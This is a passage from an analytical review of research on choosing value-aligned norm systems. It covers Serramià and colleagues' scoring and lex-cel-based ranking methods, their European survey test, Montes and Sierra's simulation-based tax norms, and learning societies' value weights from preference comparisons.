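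Serramià and colleagues direct the objection at their AAMAS 2018 paper, but their arithmetic fits the AIES paper better. It uses fixed scores of 1 and 2 and lets norms promote values but not demote them. The AAMAS paper uses random numbers in place of the 1s. If those numbers are uniformly distributed and norms only promote values, the three checks outscore free passage three times out of four. If each check also fully demotes free movement, as in the AAMAS paper's own border example, free passage has the highest raw total. The objection is therefore decisive against the AIES score, but whether it holds against the AAMAS score depends on the ratings and the random numbers.

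### Ranking norm systems without adding up value scores

Serramià and colleagues propose an alternative that uses only the order of the values. They use this order to rank norms, and then use the ranking of norms to rank norm systems.

The calculation first replaces each value with the set of norms that support it. Free movement ranks above safety, so the set containing only free passage ranks above the set containing the three checks.

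The next method, lex-cel (short for lexicographic excellence), ranks individuals when only groups have been ranked. Giulia Bernardi, Roberto Lucchetti and Stefano Moretti published it in 2019. It counts how often each norm appears in the sets at each level. Free passage is in the top set but not the second, so its counts are (1, 0). Each of the three checks has counts of (0, 1). The full method adds a last count for the unranked sets, but here that count is 7 for every norm, so it makes no difference. Lex-cel compares the counts in dictionary order, looking at the second position only if the first is tied. Free passage therefore comes first, and the three checks tie for second place.

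Anti-lex-cel, which the group invented, then ranks norm systems. It counts how many norms a system contains from each rank and again compares the counts from left to right.

| Norm system | Norms from each rank | AIES value support | Sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free passage and all three checks | (1, 3) | 5 | No |
| Free passage | (1, 0) | 2 | Yes |
| All three checks | (0, 3) | 3 | Yes |
| Any two checks | (0, 2) | 2 | Yes |

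The best system overall contains a conflict, so the authority chooses the best sound system, free passage. Adding any number of checks would not change this choice, because a system with a top-ranked norm ranks above every system without one.

Serramià and colleagues still solve the problem by adding up numbers. To avoid ranking every norm system, they give each norm a weight equal to 1 plus the combined weight of all norms in lower ranks. Each check then weighs 1 and free passage weighs 4, so free passage outweighs the three checks together by 4 to 3. They prove that these totals always put norm systems in the same order as anti-lex-cel. This weakens the claim in *Value-aligned AI* that additivity itself causes the problem. The AIES score goes wrong because it makes each value outweigh only the sum of all lower values counted once, rather than the sum of all lower-ranked norms that might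 be enacted.

Such weights grow quickly. With ten ranks of 100 norms each, a top-ranked norm would weigh 101⁹, or about 10¹⁸, which is too large for solvers to handle exactly with ordinary arithmetic. An authority could avoid this by first maximising the number of top-ranked norms, then fixing that number and doing the same for each lower rank in turn.

The 2020 paper also repairs two faults in the earlier constraints. Free passage now excludes the narrower forms for locals and visitors, and the rule against enacting all of a norm's children applies only when there are at least two. But a new rule forbids exclusive norms from supporting the same value. Driving on the left and driving on the right exclude each other and both support safety, so the authority would have to call them substitutable to avoid the rule.

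The new method still counts norms. If the society values free movement and safety equally, all four norms share one rank and the method picks the largest sound system. It then chooses the three checks over free passage only because people proposed more of them. Serramia and colleagues report the same outcome in their full example with seven norms, and do not treat it as a problem. They also keep the assumption that adding a norm always improves a system, and leave demotion for future work.

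### The case for adding up

Someone who ranks free movement above safety may still reject a large loss of safety for a tiny gain in free movement. Most people would accept some delay at the border to keep weapons off aircraft, even if they rank free movement first. Anti-lex-cel gives the higher-ranked value absolute priority. Adding up scores lets enough support for a lesser value outweigh a little support for a greater one, which is often what people want from a compromise.

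Summing also takes into account how strongly a norm promotes or demotes a value. In the 2020 method, a norm either promotes a value or doesn't, so a rule that saves travellers one minute would count as much for free movement as opening the border. Serramia Amoros later added labels for different degrees of promotion and demotion, in a version called multi-criteria lex-cel. From these labels, the authority can tell that one norm promotes a value more strongly than another, but not how many weak promotions are worth one strong one.

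The other advantage of adding up scores is that an authority can weigh values against cost. Suppose each check costs 2, free passage costs nothing, the budget is 6 and the AIES paper's three criteria count equally. Free passage then scores 0.55 and the three checks 0.45, so the saving outweighs the checks' lead on values and representation. The 2020 method leaves out cost. An authority using it could add a budget limit, but could not conclude that a small ethical gain is too expensive. If the authority ranked cost above or below the values, whichever came lower would only break ties.

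The same group again added up the support of each norm in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023), and listed as a limitation that their approach is "inherently utilitarian".

Neither side can settle the matter from the ranking alone, because a ranking doesn't show how much of one value is worth a given amount of another. The AIES method fills that gap with doubling, and the 2020 method with absolute priority. For a value a society refuses to trade, such as freedom from torture, the 2020 method is clearly better. For values like free movement and safety, a sum makes more sense, provided the weights come from the society, not a formula.

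### What it means for a norm to promote a value

In the 2018 student summary, Serramià acknowledged that he had little basis for the inputs: no formal definition of a moral value, no account of how values relate to one another, and no way to find out what a society prefers. He suspected that values, like norms, might exclude one another, and that this might explain why some norms conflict.

The 2023 paper offers a definition. Serramia and colleagues define a moral value by how it judges actions. Each action gets two ratings between −1 and 1, one for doing it and one for not doing it. The two ratings cannot both be positive or both be negative. The software then works out how far a norm promotes the value:

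- an obligation scores half the difference between the rating for doing the action and the rating for not doing it
- a prohibition scores the same amount with the opposite sign
- a permission scores a fraction of what the obligation would score, and the decision maker chooses the fraction.

In the paper's version of the litter example, clearing litter from one's path rates 0.8 for civility and leaving it rates 0, so obliging agents to clear it promotes civility by 0.4. For timeliness, clearing it rates −0.5 and leaving it rates 0.5, so the obligation scores −0.5. Civility ranks first and counts double, which gives a total of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Obliging agents to clean up all the litter they see scores 0, and permitting them to kick litter aside scores −1, so the first obligation is the best of the three.

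This improves on asking for a number for each norm. A decision maker can no longer claim that obliging an action and prohibiting it both promote civility, and one pair of ratings covers every norm about the action. But somebody still has to choose numbers such as 0.8. People now judge actions instead of norms, which may make the judgement easier to argue about, but the definition doesn't show that the judgement is right.

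### The test on European survey data

Serramià and colleagues try to get the ratings from the public, using the 2017 round of the European Value Study, a large survey of Europeans' beliefs. They consider two values, religion and permissiveness, and four norms, two that permit or prohibit adoption by homosexual couples and two that permit or prohibit divorce when it is justified. They compare Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic, each with about 1,200 to 1,700 respondents.

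They divide each country's respondents by whether religion is important in their lives. The religious group represents the value of religion, and the non-religious group represents permissiveness. The larger group's value ranks first, and each value is weighted by its group's share of respondents. Each value's ratings come from its group's answers to two other questions, which ask whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples and whether divorce can be justified.

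| Country | Weight of religion | Weight of permissiveness | Score for permitting adoption | Score for permitting divorce | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.70 | Permit both |
| Albania | 0.72 | 0.28 | −0.62 | −0.29 | Prohibit both |
| Czech Republic | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.25 | Permit both |

"Exploiting Moral Values to Choose the Right Norms" concludes that decisions depend on a society's value system, but its calculation doesn't support this. The calculation multiplies each group's average answer by that group's share of respondents and adds the two results, which gives the average answer of everyone surveyed, apart from people who skipped a question. Dividing the respondents in any other way, such as by height, would have produced the same scores. The values therefore play no part in the outcome, and the study is in effect an opinion poll on adoption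 and divorce.

The paper's general scoring rule would give 2 to the first value and 1 to the second, so their ranking would affect the totals. But the rule could change only one of the six decisions, because religious and non-religious respondents' ratings have opposite signs only on Czech adoption, where they are −0.09 and 0.12.

The Albanian figures raise a further doubt. Adoption by homosexual couples scores −0.58 there under the value called permissiveness. Serramià and colleagues take this to mean that Albanians interpret permissiveness differently. A simpler explanation is that the score reflects what non-religious Albanians think of such adoption, whatever values they hold.

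Serramià and co-authors present the study as an illustration and say that a full defence of the chosen values is outside the paper's scope. They still had to choose the values, the candidate norms and the questions that stand for each action. These choices matter because a person can doubt that a couple would be good parents without wanting the law to forbid them to adopt. Averaging scores can also lead to a recommendation to take a right away from a minority because most respondents disapprove.

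### Judging norms by their results

Nieves Montes and Carles Sierra think a method for choosing norms should not start by asking people which norms promote which values. In *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (2022), they object that the 2018 method takes those links as given "without further justification". They would instead simulate a society under the norms and measure how well its final state satisfies each value. Under their approach, a form that is supposed to support safety would get no credit if nobody read it.

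They also search differently. An earlier version, *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2021), contrasts choosing norms from a list with fixing the kinds of norm in advance and tuning their numbers. Its example is a tax system for 200 simulated agents, ten of whom try to evade tax. The norms set the tax rates for five wealth groups, the share of the common fund each group gets back, the chance of catching an evader and the fine. A search program tries many combinations and keeps those that score best after ten rounds.

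Serramià and co-authors measure equality by the Gini index, which measures how unevenly a society divides its wealth, and fairness by the share of evaders who end up in the poorest fifth. Both scores run from −1 to 1. The best norms for equality score 0.95 on equality but only −0.28 on fairness, meaning that about 36% of evaders finish in the poorest fifth. Some evaders become much richer than the average honest agent. The best norms for fairness score 0.93 on fairness and still score 0.60 on equality.

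These results give one answer to Serramià's question about how values relate. Equality and fairness conflict badly under one set of tax rules but fairly mildly under another, so a fixed list of incompatible values would be misleading. A decision maker who only stated which norms support which values would probably not have predicted this difference.

But the method is only as good as its simulation and formulas. In the tax example, evaders keep evading whatever the fine, so the simulation cannot show any deterrent effect of a heavy fine. The norms tuned for fairness take 72% and 66% of the wealth of the two richest groups in every round, and they impoverish honest agents along with evaders. The fairness formula does not penalize this because it measures only where the evaders finish. The designer decides what fairness means, just as the decision maker in the AIES method decides what a norm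 supports.

Some values also concern how an authority treats people, whatever the results. A ban on humiliating searches respects travellers' dignity even if the final distribution of wealth or safety is unchanged. Montes and Sierra call the earlier approach implicitly deontological, meaning that it judges a norm by what it requires, not by its consequences. This is compatible with the 2023 paper's use of the label "utilitarian" for its own approach, because "deontological" refers to where a norm's score comes from and "utilitarian" refers to adding the scores up. Measuring results is the better approach for traffic or tax rules, whose effects an authority can simulate reasonably well, but a declared judgement is hard to avoid for rights.

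### Learning preferences from comparisons

The remaining gap was how to find out what a society prefers. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, do this by asking agents which of two behaviours they prefer overall and which is better for each value separately. Their program uses the answers about single values to learn what each value means in that setting. It uses the overall preferences to learn how heavily agents weigh the values, and it groups agents with similar weights.

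The researchers tested the program on simulated agents in two artificial environments. In one, 15 firefighters with five value systems balance professionalism against "proximity", the researchers' term for saving lives at all costs. In the other, 28 agents with fourteen value systems judge how a car should balance reaching its destination, safety and comfort. The researchers held back half of each agent's initial comparisons for testing and ran each method ten times.

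| Average share of test comparisons predicted correctly | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| New method, overall preferences | 96.8% | 90.8% |
| Best rival method, overall preferences | 92.2% | 89.0% |
| New method, hardest single value | 95.1% (proximity) | 74.8% (comfort) |

The program found four or five groups of firefighters, close to the true five, but only four to six groups in the car environment, which had fourteen value systems. It still predicted most choices there, which suggests that many of those value systems differed little in practice. Learning to behave as a group would want was harder. Among the firefighters, only 47.1% of the learned groups' weights led to behaviour that exactly matched one of the best available compromises, although the rest came close.

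These experiments show that the program can recover value systems that exist and have the form it was built to find. The agents all shared one meaning for each value and combined values by adding them up with fixed weights. Real people may disagree about what safety means, or may refuse to trade away any more of it beyond some point. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues had tried an earlier version on real data about single decisions, and they leave weights that change with context to future work. They also say that real applications would have to use fewer questions.

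The weights are this method's most useful product for choosing norms. A person's comparison of a quick, risky route with a slow, safe one shows how much speed they will give up for safety. An authority with such weights could add up scores without the AIES paper's doubling rule, but it would still need to avoid counting the same benefit more than once when norms overlap.

People would still have to choose the list of values and the behaviours to compare, and decide what to do when the groups disagree. The program can give each group its own policy, but travellers at a border are all subject to the same norms, so the authority must decide how much each group's weights should count.
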